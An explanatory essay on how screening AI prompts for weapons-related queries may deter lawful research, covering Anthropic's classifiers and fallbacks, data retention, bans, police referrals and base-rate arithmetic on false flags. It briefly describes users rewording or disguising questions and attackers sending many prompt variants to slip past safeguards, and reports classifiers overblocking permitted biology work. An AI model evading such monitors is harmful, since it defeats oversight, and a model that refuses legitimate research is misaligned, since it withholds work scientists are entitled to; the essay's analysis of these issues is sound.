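# Chilling effects of monitoring AI use for weapons-relevant queries on legitimate science

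## What is a chilling effect, and why might screening AI prompts cause one?

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful activity because they fear being watched, misjudged or punished. The term comes from American free-speech law. It is now relevant to laboratory science because AI companies screen what users type for signs of work on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and a good deal of ordinary research looks similar on the surface. For example, a virologist working on a live vaccine, which is made from a weakened form of a virus, might want to ask an AI assistant how earlier vaccine strains recovered their strength. As she types, she realizes that without her name or laboratory attached, the question could seem to come from someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. She does not know whether a person would read it or whether her university would hear of it, so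 she deletes it and reads review articles instead.

The virologist never asked her question, so her case differs from blocking, in which a system refuses or downgrades a request that someone actually made. Other cases fall between the two. A scientist may reword her question, for example by leaving out the name of the pathogen, and settle for a vaguer answer. Or she may take it to another tool, such as a rival company's assistant or a model that runs on her own computer. The company's logs include both blocked and reworded questions, though a reworded question looks like an innocuous query about something else. The company has no record of questions taken to another tool, which are recorded elsewhere if at all, or of questions that were never asked.

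A change in behavior is a chilling effect only if fear causes it. A toxicologist who switches AI assistants because she worries about a mark against her account is holding back, whereas one who switches because the old assistant keeps refusing is only annoyed. The activity must also be lawful. Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), still the standard legal account, distinguishes the "benign deterrence" of acts that a rule exists to prevent from the "invidious" chilling of protected ones. Under this distinction, a screen that deters a would-be poisoner is working as intended.

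Lawyers usually think of chilling effects as caused by the state. *Chill* (Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, 2026) quotes several scholars' definitions, some of which name a law or governmental action as the cause. An AI company is not part of the government, so the constitutional doctrine mostly does not apply to it, but people may still hold back. In 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (Penney, 2025) describes a survey of over 2,200 American social media users some months later, in which 42% said the scandal had changed how they behaved on Facebook and a quarter said they censored their own posts. These are self-reports, and a scandal over stolen data is very different from a safety filter, but they make it hard to argue that only governments can cause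 chilling effects.

### Why lawful research looks suspicious

Dual-use research is work whose methods or results could serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains how the company screens one of its Claude models, gives two examples. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Taken alone, either step could look like the start of an attempt to cause harm. Capable malicious users also know how to disguise a dangerous task as routine research, so they would explain their purpose the same way an honest scientist does.

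The biology requests that Anthropic still withheld from Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 included virology, toxicology and molecular design, and so covered much of professional drug development. In chemistry, the worry is help with making or dispersing toxic agents, but nerve agents and many insecticides act on the same enzyme, so a chemist may have good reason to ask about it. In cybersecurity, the sensitive item is often working code that exploits a software flaw. An intruder could use that code, but an engineer may also need it to convince a sceptical manager that the flaw is real.

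Companies sort such requests with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read prompts or outputs and flag those in a restricted category. A flag may lead to a refusal or to a fallback, where a less capable model answers instead of the one the user chose.

A false positive is a flag on a request that the stated rule was not meant to catch, so the count depends on whose rule one applies. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then narrowed the classifier in August and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. The company expected this to help mainly with everyday health and educational questions, such as what a lab result means. Its scheme sorts requests into the clearly harmful, the dual-use, a safety margin of very probably benign ones, and the clearly benign. A flag in the safety margin counts as a false positive. A flag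 on the virologist's question would not, because virology falls in the dual-use band, which the classifier is meant to catch. A company could therefore have no false positives by its own rule and still block an honest vaccine researcher like her.

### Fear of a penalty, or the pull of the norm

*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) sets out Schauer's explanation of why people hold back before anyone has stopped them, which begins with the possibility of legal error. A person may be quite sure that what she plans is lawful and still fear punishment, because courts make mistakes, statutes are vague and a defence costs money even when it succeeds. She weighs the risk and stays silent. The US Supreme Court described the same behaviour in 1964, when it said that critics of officials, under a harsh libel rule, would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

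Under this theory, a scientist asks an AI system a lawful question if B is larger than p × C, where B is the advantage of the AI's answer over the next best source, p is the chance that the question brings trouble, and C is the harm that trouble would do her, including the time it takes to clear her name. Suppose the answer would save her three hours and an inquiry by her university would take up three hundred. Then she should not ask if she puts the chance of an inquiry above one in a hundred. Her decision depends on her own estimate of that chance, even though it may be wildly wrong. B also covers only her own gain. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky argue that free speech deserves special protection partly because others benefit from it, and a similar point holds for research, since her calculation leaves out the patients who might one day receive the vaccine. Where a good textbook would serve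 nearly as well, B is small, so she is easily deterred but little is lost.

On this account, scientists would hold back most on questions near the edge of the restricted category and where the rules are vague. Those with more to lose, such as a junior researcher whose contract is up for renewal, would hold back more than others. Clear rules and a quick appeal would lead scientists to ask the questions they had been withholding. A scientist who had never heard of the screening would not change her behaviour.

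Penney, a legal scholar and social scientist, thinks this account overestimates how carefully people calculate. He cites crime research finding that most people don't know the law, and a review of deterrence studies that found "modest to negligible" effects. In his view, people who are unsure how to act do what they believe others would do in their place. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, gives the example of a crowded bus stop, where no rule requires a queue but people form one anyway, and anyone who cuts in can expect a scolding.

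In a classic experiment from the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move because of an optical illusion. People tested alone gave widely different answers, but people who answered aloud in groups of three converged on a shared figure and kept to it when they were later tested alone. Penney takes this as evidence that people settle uncertainty by looking for a norm and can go on following it in private. Some of his other evidence is weaker. In the "watching eye" experiments, pictures of eyes seemed to make people behave better, but two later meta-analyses found that such pictures did not make people more generous. Penney cites other reviews that still find an effect on antisocial behaviour.

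Conformity predicts a different pattern for the virologist. She may hold back without fearing a penalty, because the question feels like one that respectable people do not ask a chatbot. She may also ask a blander question or switch to a less sensitive pathogen. These changes count as part of the chilling effect, since Penney stresses that chilling effects shape what people do as well as silencing them. Her response would depend largely on her laboratory. If her colleagues routinely ask about toxins, she will too, but if they usually disguise their questions to get past the filter, she may learn to do that instead.

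In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney named four conditions that strengthen a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty, a personal threat, and the power of whoever makes the threat. AI screening plausibly involves all four to some degree. Observation is the least certain, since users may not feel watched by software as they would by a colleague. How personal the threat is could vary greatly, from a general notice that the company screens prompts, which is a weak threat, to a warning about the user's own account, which is a much stronger one.

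The two theories differ on what would remedy the chilling effect. Suppose a company promised, and scientists believed, that a flag would never lead to anything worse than a refused answer. Schauer's reasoning implies that scientists should then ask most of the questions they had been avoiding. Penney's implies that they would keep avoiding some until they saw their colleagues asking. Penney still thinks deterrence helps explain cases where surveillance or enforcement singles people out. Both mechanisms probably operate, but nobody has measured their relative effects on scientists who use AI.

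There is also an older doubt about whether chilling effects are significant. Penney reports that the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick called the empirical basis for such claims "flimsy", and that others have found little sign that surveillance changes behaviour. In response, he cites a growing body of studies, including his own. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that traffic to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after the Snowden revelations about US government surveillance in June 2013. That is reason enough to take the possibility seriously, though virologists who need information for funded research may respond differently from Wikipedia readers.

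### How many scientists are exposed

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that nearly half of the scientists surveyed use some form of AI every day. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). "Some form of AI" includes specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures, which respondents used about as much as coding assistants. The share who type questions to a general-purpose assistant every day may well be lower.

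Company logs also suggest how widely scientists use AI. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages, and a filter for weapons work should rarely interfere with an edit to a grant application. But OpenAI's summary of the research, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Those exploring a new direction often asked it to suggest what to investigate. If scientists hold back at that stage, the project may never take shape. The academics in the study had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so they are probably keener on AI than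 their colleagues.

Exposure in this sense means only that a scientist uses an AI system that may screen her prompts. Most of the scientists counted here study nothing that a weapons classifier would flag. A much smaller group, in fields such as virology, toxicology and computer security, is at real risk of a chilling effect, and these totals don't show how large that group is.

### A loss that leaves no record

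Those 207,000 sessions don't include the questions scientists decided not to ask, and logging more sessions wouldn't capture them either. A scientist who meets a refusal can complain, appeal or post a screenshot, but the virologist has nothing to show anyone because she never asked. If enough people like her gave up, the company would see fewer flags, just as it would if its classifier had become more accurate.

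American courts have struggled with the same difficulty. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people whose political groups the US Army had watched during the Vietnam War argued that the surveillance deterred them from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, holding that a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific objective harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists said they were avoiding sensitive conversations for fear that the government was listening. They lost because they could not show that it had intercepted their calls or was likely to. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky point out that nobody could have shown this, since the National Security Agency does not tell the people it listens to. They argue that the Court entirely missed the complaint, because the injury was the conversations that never happened. They also find no consistent rule for when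 the Court accepts claims of chill, as it has in other cases.

The judges had some reason to be cautious, though. A lack of records can neither prove nor disprove a chilling effect, so anyone who dislikes a safety filter can claim that it is stifling research. Scientists may also move away from bold or sensitive topics for other reasons. Codreanu and colleagues' respondents reported a "tilt toward safer questions" in their AI-assisted work, which most likely means less adventurous science. That tilt could come from how the models work or what funders reward, rather than from fear of monitoring. Demonstrating a chilling effect requires establishing what the virologist would have asked if nobody had been screening, and only she knows that she nearly asked anything.

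## What happens when a scientist's question is flagged?

Suppose the virologist decides to send her question to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. A safety classifier checks the question and either lets it through or sends it to a weaker model. Anthropic may also keep a copy, let an employee read it, warn her, close her account or, if it believes somebody is in danger, contact the police. The same data rules cover two later versions, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which both appear in *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards.

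### The automatic check

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 is available to a small group of approved users, with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 is open to the public but reroutes certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day. The public model could therefore answer the virologist's question well, but a filter may reroute the question first.

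The classifiers run on every request and check both what the user types and what the model writes. They also check everything else the model reads, including attached files, web search results and its memory of past chats, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The virologist could trigger one by asking for help with the grammar of a manuscript that describes how a vaccine strain regained its virulence.

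Claude can also decline a question without a classifier being involved. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* treats refusals by Claude and by a classifier as separate events, but software connected to the model receives the same "refusal" code for both. The programmer has to check a further label to see which classifier fired.

Screening continues after a scientist gets an answer. When Anthropic first put classifiers of this kind on a public model, Claude Opus 4, it also added a second layer of monitoring that examines conversations afterwards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that these monitors perform better because nobody is waiting for them to finish, but they cannot stop an answer that has already been sent. The company uses them to find misuse that the first check missed and to estimate how often that check misfires. Automated systems also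 assess the stored conversations of Fable 5 users.

### The written rules and the safety margin

Anthropic trains the classifier using written rules, which it calls a constitution. The 2025 version sorted uses of the model into prohibited uses, uses that might be acceptable but had some bearing on weapons, and clearly acceptable uses. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial questions and answers of each kind, then trained the classifier on them to block the harmful exchanges and allow the permitted ones.

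Anthropic intended those first classifiers to be narrow. Biosecurity experts had told the company that making a weapon is a long process that often fails, so an AI system would mostly help by assisting repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic did not mean to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, but it admitted that the classifiers often did.

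Anthropic chose a much broader filter for Fable 5. It had found in tests that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a would-be attacker significant help that was not available elsewhere. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate dangerous biology from the rest, and it estimated that waiting for one would delay the release by weeks or months. So it launched the model with a near-total block on biology, knowing this would frustrate biologists.

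The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that users complained of harmless requests triggering the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session in the middle of a task, and that the over-blocking became a running joke. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. That figure covers all users, most of whom presumably never asked about biology, so virologists may well have been affected more often.

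Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in much more detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use material. These changes led to the 85% fall in biology fallbacks that Anthropic announced on 7 August.

Biology requests range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, and the classifier sends every request beyond a certain point on this range to the weaker model. If that point were exactly where dual-use research begins, any small error would let some dual-use requests through. Anthropic therefore sets it some way into the harmless part of the range, and the harmless requests beyond it make up the safety margin. At launch, the margin included nearly all of harmless biology. The retrained classifier can make finer distinctions,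 so Anthropic could narrow the margin.

The August change did not extend to dual-use research itself, and Anthropic still advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. It tells users to expect fallbacks on "a large fraction" of dual-use queries. Some queries will still pass, but the virologist cannot predict which of hers will, because the company gives users a list of topics rather than the rules themselves. By Schauer's reasoning, that vagueness could deter her, provided she fears something worse than a weaker answer.

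### What she sees when the classifier fires

The scientist's question about earlier vaccine strains is virology, so the classifier probably flags it. If it does, Fable 5 passes the question to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. At launch the substitute was the older Opus 4.8. She sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Anthropic apologized and then made its guardrails visible to users within two days of the launch, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026).

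The conversation then stays with Opus 5 unless she switches back. If she does, the classifier may flag the conversation again because it still contains her original question, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first. She can also turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and she decides whether to reword the question or send it to the weaker model.

A scientist whose question is flagged may not lose much, because Anthropic expects Opus to give a helpful answer to most legitimate questions that Fable 5 will not answer. But Opus 5 also has safeguards and may refuse too, in which case her only immediate option is to edit the message and try again. The newest Opus model, Opus 5.5, will not help her either. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so it has classifiers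 similar to Fable 5's and sends virology questions to Opus 5. The restrictions depend on what a model can do, so scientists should expect to meet them in more products as ordinary models improve.

Her laboratory may instead use Claude through its own software. In that case, a flagged question gets a refusal unless the programmer has set up a fallback to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The refusal includes a category, in this case "bio", and usually a short explanation. After a fallback, later messages in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, even if they are harmless.

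The virologist's laboratory also pays for some of these refusals. Anthropic charges for a biology request that it blocks before producing any output, to discourage people from probing the safeguards on a large scale. It says it charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, and under its own rule a flag on the virologist's question does not count as a false positive.

She has little recourse at this stage. She can report the block through a feedback button, and Anthropic uses such reports to narrow the classifier, but it describes no procedure for having a person reconsider her question. Her institution can apply for trusted access. Otherwise, she can only reword her question. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, written for an earlier model, advised customers whose applications did not specifically need biology or chemistry to rephrase their requests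 to avoid those subjects. It also warned that strings of code-like characters could set off the filters because they resemble attempts to disguise a message. A biologist who had pasted in encoded data could therefore have been blocked for reasons unrelated to her science.

### How cyber screening differs

A security engineer goes through much the same steps. According to Anthropic's *Executive Summary* (2026), the rules separate prohibited work with little or no defensive use, such as developing ransomware, from risky dual-use work, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Fable 5 will help with routine security tasks, but Anthropic warns users to expect frequent fallbacks. The fallback model is still Opus 4.8, not Opus 5.

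Whether a request is flagged can depend on the form of the material. With Opus 5, an engineer can scan a program's source code for flaws, but the same search on a compiled program, the version a computer runs, may trigger a fallback. This policy makes some sense because the people who wrote a program have its source code, while an outsider often has only the compiled version. But defenders also have to inspect software that other companies wrote.

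Anthropic does not charge for cyber requests that it refuses before any output. It charges for such refusals only where false positives are lowest, so it evidently finds more false positives in cybersecurity than in biology. A security engineer also has a more direct remedy than a virologist, because she can use Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form to request looser safeguards on some models, whereas the equivalent biology programme is for organisations.

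### What the company keeps, and who can read it

If the virologist has an ordinary personal account and deletes a conversation, Anthropic will remove it from its systems within 30 days. But if the company's classifiers flag the conversation as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to its page *How long do you store my data?*. It can also use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models, even if she has opted out of training. That provision is in both the old and new versions of the privacy policy, which ConductAtlas has published side by side.

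Anthropic's pages on fallbacks and data storage do not make clear whether a fallback counts as a flag of this kind. It would be odd to record a question to Fable 5 about live vaccines as a violation, since asking it breaks no law and the company lets a weaker model answer. But the virologist would have to guess whether her question will be deleted in a month or kept for years.

Some business customers used earlier Claude models on the condition that Anthropic stored nothing, but with Fable 5 the company began to require 30 days of storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* attributes the change to attacks that only become visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. An honest scientist who follows the company's advice to edit and retry produces a similar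 pattern, though on a far smaller scale.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read what these customers' staff have typed. If an automated system flags something, a small number of approved reviewers may open it, and the system records each access in a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it.

Many businesses still objected, especially in regulated industries. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company began letting eligible customers use the model with no storage while it built a system that keeps the monitoring data on the customer's own servers. In August, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring its most advanced models without keeping customers' prompts. Neither change would stop a classifier from flagging the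 virologist's question. Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement rules to customers who use the model with no storage.

### Warnings and bans

Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its policy. For customers who connect through their own software, the warnings depend on the amount of violating activity across the whole account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. If a department shares one account, each scientist's flags could therefore count against her colleagues. A user who thinks a warning is mistaken can email the company.

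The next step is a ban. Anthropic's listed reasons for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy, so a single awkward question should not be enough. A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, though Anthropic warns that replies are currently slower than normal. She can usually export her data, but the company may restrict what she gets, depending on the violation.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, which shows that the company sometimes bans people by mistake. The figures cover every sort of violation, including accounts opened from countries where the company does not offer its service, so they can't be used to estimate how many scientists were affected.

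Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic may also ask people with personal accounts to prove their age or identity. This can involve a government identity document and a selfie, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. If a scientist had been asking questions under a private email address, the check would attach her legal name to them. Under the new policy, Anthropic may also link an account registered with an employer's email address to that employer's business account. This gives the virologist some reason to worry that her university would hear of her question.

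### When a company goes to the police

Anthropic's policy on personal accounts allows it to share data with the authorities when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, for instance to prevent serious harm or deal with illegal activity. The policy already allowed disclosure to protect anyone's health and safety before its wording changed in July, though news of the change might alarm users. When a government asks for data, Anthropic requires a valid legal order, except in an emergency involving a risk of death or injury. It normally tells the user about the request.

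OpenAI's practice is better documented, because of a case in which it did not call the police. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not reported it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for this, the German broadcaster DW reported. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's head of global policy described how the company had handled the account (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected it, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", so the company closed the account and did not tell the police.

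OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. It may now refer a user who never mentions a target, method or time if experts still see a risk of imminent violence, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. OpenAI is also trying harder to catch banned users who open new accounts. *Helping people when they need it most* describes the reviewers as a small team with the authority to ban accounts. *Our commitment to community safety* confirms that the company notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others.

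These rules concern people who seem to be planning violence, and asking about vaccine strains is very different. Still, the Tumbler Ridge case gives AI companies a reason to report more doubtful cases. OpenAI drew heavy public criticism for failing to report a dangerous user, while a needless report about a harmless one would probably attract far less attention.

### Which of these steps could deter her

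A fallback mainly obstructs the scientist. In the calculation from Schauer's theory, it lowers B, the advantage of asking Fable 5 rather than looking elsewhere, but hardly affects p × C, because a weaker answer and a small charge do her little harm. The notice could still unsettle her, because she learns from it, just as she asks, that a machine has put her question in a restricted category, while the rules on storage and human review are on other pages that she may never have opened.

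Storage can put people off before they type anything or a classifier flags them, and there is some evidence that it has. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some organisations testing the model after its launch withheld their private test questions because of the 30-day storage rule. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model for the same reason, according to Willing. These organisations had confidential material or legal duties to protect and were not afraid of looking like criminals, so their caution is not quite a chilling effect. A virologist with unpublished results might also hold back to protect confidential material, but it would be hard to tell whether that or fear of suspicion had stopped her.

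Human review is more likely to frighten a scientist, because a person can misjudge her in a way that she would take personally. A ban would do more concrete harm, especially if she keeps years of work in the account or shares it with a laboratory. How much either deters her depends on whether she thinks a fallback counts towards a review or a ban.

A report to the police would be the worst outcome, but it should be very unlikely. Suppose an investigation would take 3,000 hours of her time, and she thinks each question has a one in a million chance of leading to one. Her expected loss per question is then about eleven seconds, too little to stop her from asking. At one in a thousand it is three hours, as much as the answer would save her in the earlier example. She has very little to base her estimate on, because both companies describe their thresholds in words such as "good-faith" and "credible".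 Hearing about one colleague who lost an account could change her estimate a lot.

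## How many of the people flagged are doing nothing wrong?

If very few users are malicious, most of the people a safety classifier flags will be innocent, even if the classifier is rarely wrong about any one person. Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy. Someone who makes this mistake may hear that an accurate system flagged a virologist's question and take the flag as strong evidence against her.

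### From error rates to innocent people

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged users who are in fact malicious. It depends on the prevalence p, which is the share of all users who are malicious, on the sensitivity s, which is the share of malicious users the classifier flags, and on the false-positive rate f, which is the share of innocent users it flags. Among N users, Np are malicious and the classifier flags sNp of them. The other N(1 − p) are innocent and it flags fN(1 − p) of those. Dividing the malicious users flagged by everyone flagged, N cancels out:

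positive predictive value = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are malicious, and its classifier flags 95% of the malicious users and 0.5% of the innocent ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 malicious users and about 5,000 innocent ones. The positive predictive value is then about 0.2%, meaning that about one in every 530 flagged users is malicious. The table varies the invented figures for p and f and keeps s at 95%.

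| Malicious users per million | False-positive rate | Innocent users flagged | Malicious users flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 9.5 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 4,995 | 950 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 500 | 9.5 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 50 | 9.5 | 16% |

Making malicious users ten times as common raises the predictive value about as much as making false positives ten times as rare. For innocent scientists, though, the false positive rate, f, matters far more than the share of users who are malicious, p, because the number of innocent scientists flagged barely changes with p. f is also the one the company can reduce. Better sensitivity would hardly raise the predictive value, which would still be 0.2% if the classifier caught all 10 malicious users. For a flagged user to be more likely malicious than not, the classifier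 could flag no more than about one innocent user in 105,000.

Nobody knows what share of queries are malicious. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor AI models, considers a case in which 8 of every 100 queries are malicious. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of the malicious queries and 90% of the benign ones would then be correct in 44% of its flags. If 10 queries in a million were malicious, about 1 in 11,000 of the same detector's flags would be correct.

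For biological weapons, the lower figure is probably closer. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Attacks are an imperfect guide, since a state programme may run for decades without using anything it makes. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August, it cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The share of users who are malicious must be much higher in cybersecurity, where ordinary criminals have a use for the tools. With the same error rates, a flag on a security engineer would be better evidence of malice than a flag on a virologist.

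The classifier in the example may also be more accurate than real ones. It is 190 times as likely to flag a malicious user as an innocent one, and that ratio, s divided by f, determines how much a flag should raise suspicion. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often AI models refused to assess biological sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxin sequences and 7% of the benign ones, a ratio of about 11. For Claude Sonnet 5 the ratio was about 2. The test measured refusals rather than flags on real users, and many people who ask about toxins are pharmacologists, so the ratio between malicious and innocent users would presumably be even lower.

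### What a low figure does and does not rule out

American security agencies faced this problem when they screened employees with the polygraph, or lie detector. At a U.S. Senate hearing, one speaker estimated that testing up to 20,000 employees under the rules of the time would send about 3,000 innocent people, almost half the population of Los Alamos National Laboratory, for further review. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warned that agencies might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees for a better chance of catching one threat. The agencies would also lose those employees' contributions to national security, which the screening was supposed to protect.

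A predictive value of 0.2% may still be acceptable if false flags do little harm. If each one took an hour of an innocent user's time, the 5,000 people in the example would lose about 530 hours for every malicious user flagged. That is a small loss if flagging that user lowers the risk of an epidemic even slightly. But if every flag led to the 300-hour university inquiry that the virologist imagined, they would lose about 158,000 hours per malicious user. A classifier could therefore be accurate enough to trigger a fallback but far too inaccurate to justify a ban.

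A second check can close some of that gap. If a reviewer looks at everyone flagged and keeps the flag on 90% of the malicious users but only 1% of the innocent ones, about 9 malicious and 50 innocent people would remain, and the predictive value would rise to about 15%. This works only if the reviewer has information that the classifier lacked. A person who only rereads the same ambiguous question will tend to make the same mistakes. The polygraph's record supports this. According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the test performed well above chance in investigations of specific, known events such as crimes, but was too inaccurate for screening a whole workforce for spies.

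### An average over everyone hides the biologists

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 had fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions, which is compatible with a near-total block on biology. If 2% of 1,000,000 sessions were about biology and 90% of those fell back, there would be 18,000 fallbacks. If 1% of the remaining sessions also fell back, mostly over cybersecurity, they would add 9,800. The overall rate would then be only 2.8%, even though biologists would lose the model they chose in nine out of ten biology sessions.

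The 5% is not a false-positive rate either, because it includes fallbacks that the rule was meant to produce and counts sessions, not people. At that rate, someone who opens ten sessions a day would get a fallback every other day on average.

Even an accurate false-positive rate depends on whose questions are counted. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an early version of Anthropic's screen, reports that it wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. On GPQA, a test written to challenge experts, the rate was 26.05%, about 17 times as high. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes and were just as hard to trick, so the researchers attributed the errors to the classifier's limited ability and expected them to become less common. Much has changed since, but *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*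 (2026) also found refusal rates well above 5% on routine medical material.

The 85% fall in biology fallbacks that Anthropic announced in August has the same weakness. Suppose that, of every 100 biology fallbacks before the change, 88 came from people asking about symptoms, lab results or homework and 12 came from professional researchers. Anthropic could then have achieved the whole reduction by letting through 85 of the 88 everyday questions, and the researchers would have noticed no difference. We would need the fallback rate for professional biologists alone, before and after the change, to know whether it helped them.

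### Fifty steps, fifty chances

The example of a million users treated f as a rate per person, but Anthropic's classifiers check every request, and a scientist's project may involve hundreds. If the chance of a false flag on one step is f, the chance of getting through that step without one is 1 − f. The chance of getting through n steps is (1 − f)^n, provided the steps are independent, so the chance of at least one false flag is:

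1 − (1 − f)^n

If the false-positive rate f is 0.5% per step, a 50-step task has about a 22% chance of at least one false flag, and a 200-step task has about a 63% chance. This matters more now that scientists give AI agents long jobs, which a false flag can interrupt. An agent might take 50 steps to clean and analyse one dataset.

In practice, false flags are not independent from one request to the next. A classifier that flags one of a virologist's questions is likely to flag the next, while a soil scientist may never be flagged. Suppose everyone makes the same number of requests, 1% of users work on subjects where half of all requests are falsely flagged, and no one else is ever flagged. The average rate per request is still 0.5%, but after 50 requests only about 1% of users have been flagged, not 22%, and each of them has been flagged about 25 times. So the formula probably overstates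 how many scientists are affected and understates how badly those scientists are affected. A virologist flagged 25 times also has more reason to fear a ban than one flagged once.

Repetition also makes malicious users easier to catch. A classifier that caught only 30% of a would-be attacker's requests would still have a 97% chance of flagging at least one of ten, again assuming independence. Since the experts Anthropic consulted expected an attacker to need help repeatedly, a company could in principle be lenient about single questions and judge the pattern instead. *Let Them Steal* (2026) tests a system that works roughly like this, building up a suspicion score over a session, though it is meant to catch people copying a model's knowledge rather than building weapons. In simulated medical sessions of 50 queries each, the false alarm rate was 1.3% at one threshold. At a slightly higher threshold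 there were no false alarms, even for heavy users such as a student looking up many definitions before an exam. Real scientists are less predictable than simulated ones, but the result suggests that false alarms need not increase with every question.

### Five cases in biology

This arithmetic assumes that every user is either malicious or innocent and that someone could eventually find out which. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biology cases in which the company investigated but could not tell whether the user was malicious.

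Two of the cases concerned research that could make a virus more dangerous. One was a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and lasting pain. The classifier blocked the requests, and Anthropic investigated further because the work would take place at a military research institute. In the other, a researcher at a credible institution was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. A third case was a grant application from a state-associated laboratory to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The remaining two researchers were working on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims such as new painkillers. Both had state support, and one asked Claude to describe certain proteins vaguely in progress reports.

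Each of these projects had a plausible benefit. The bird flu work might help scientists recognize a natural pandemic strain early, and the orthopoxvirus proposal explicitly aimed to weaken the virus, which is why the classifier let it through. Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could endanger them. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

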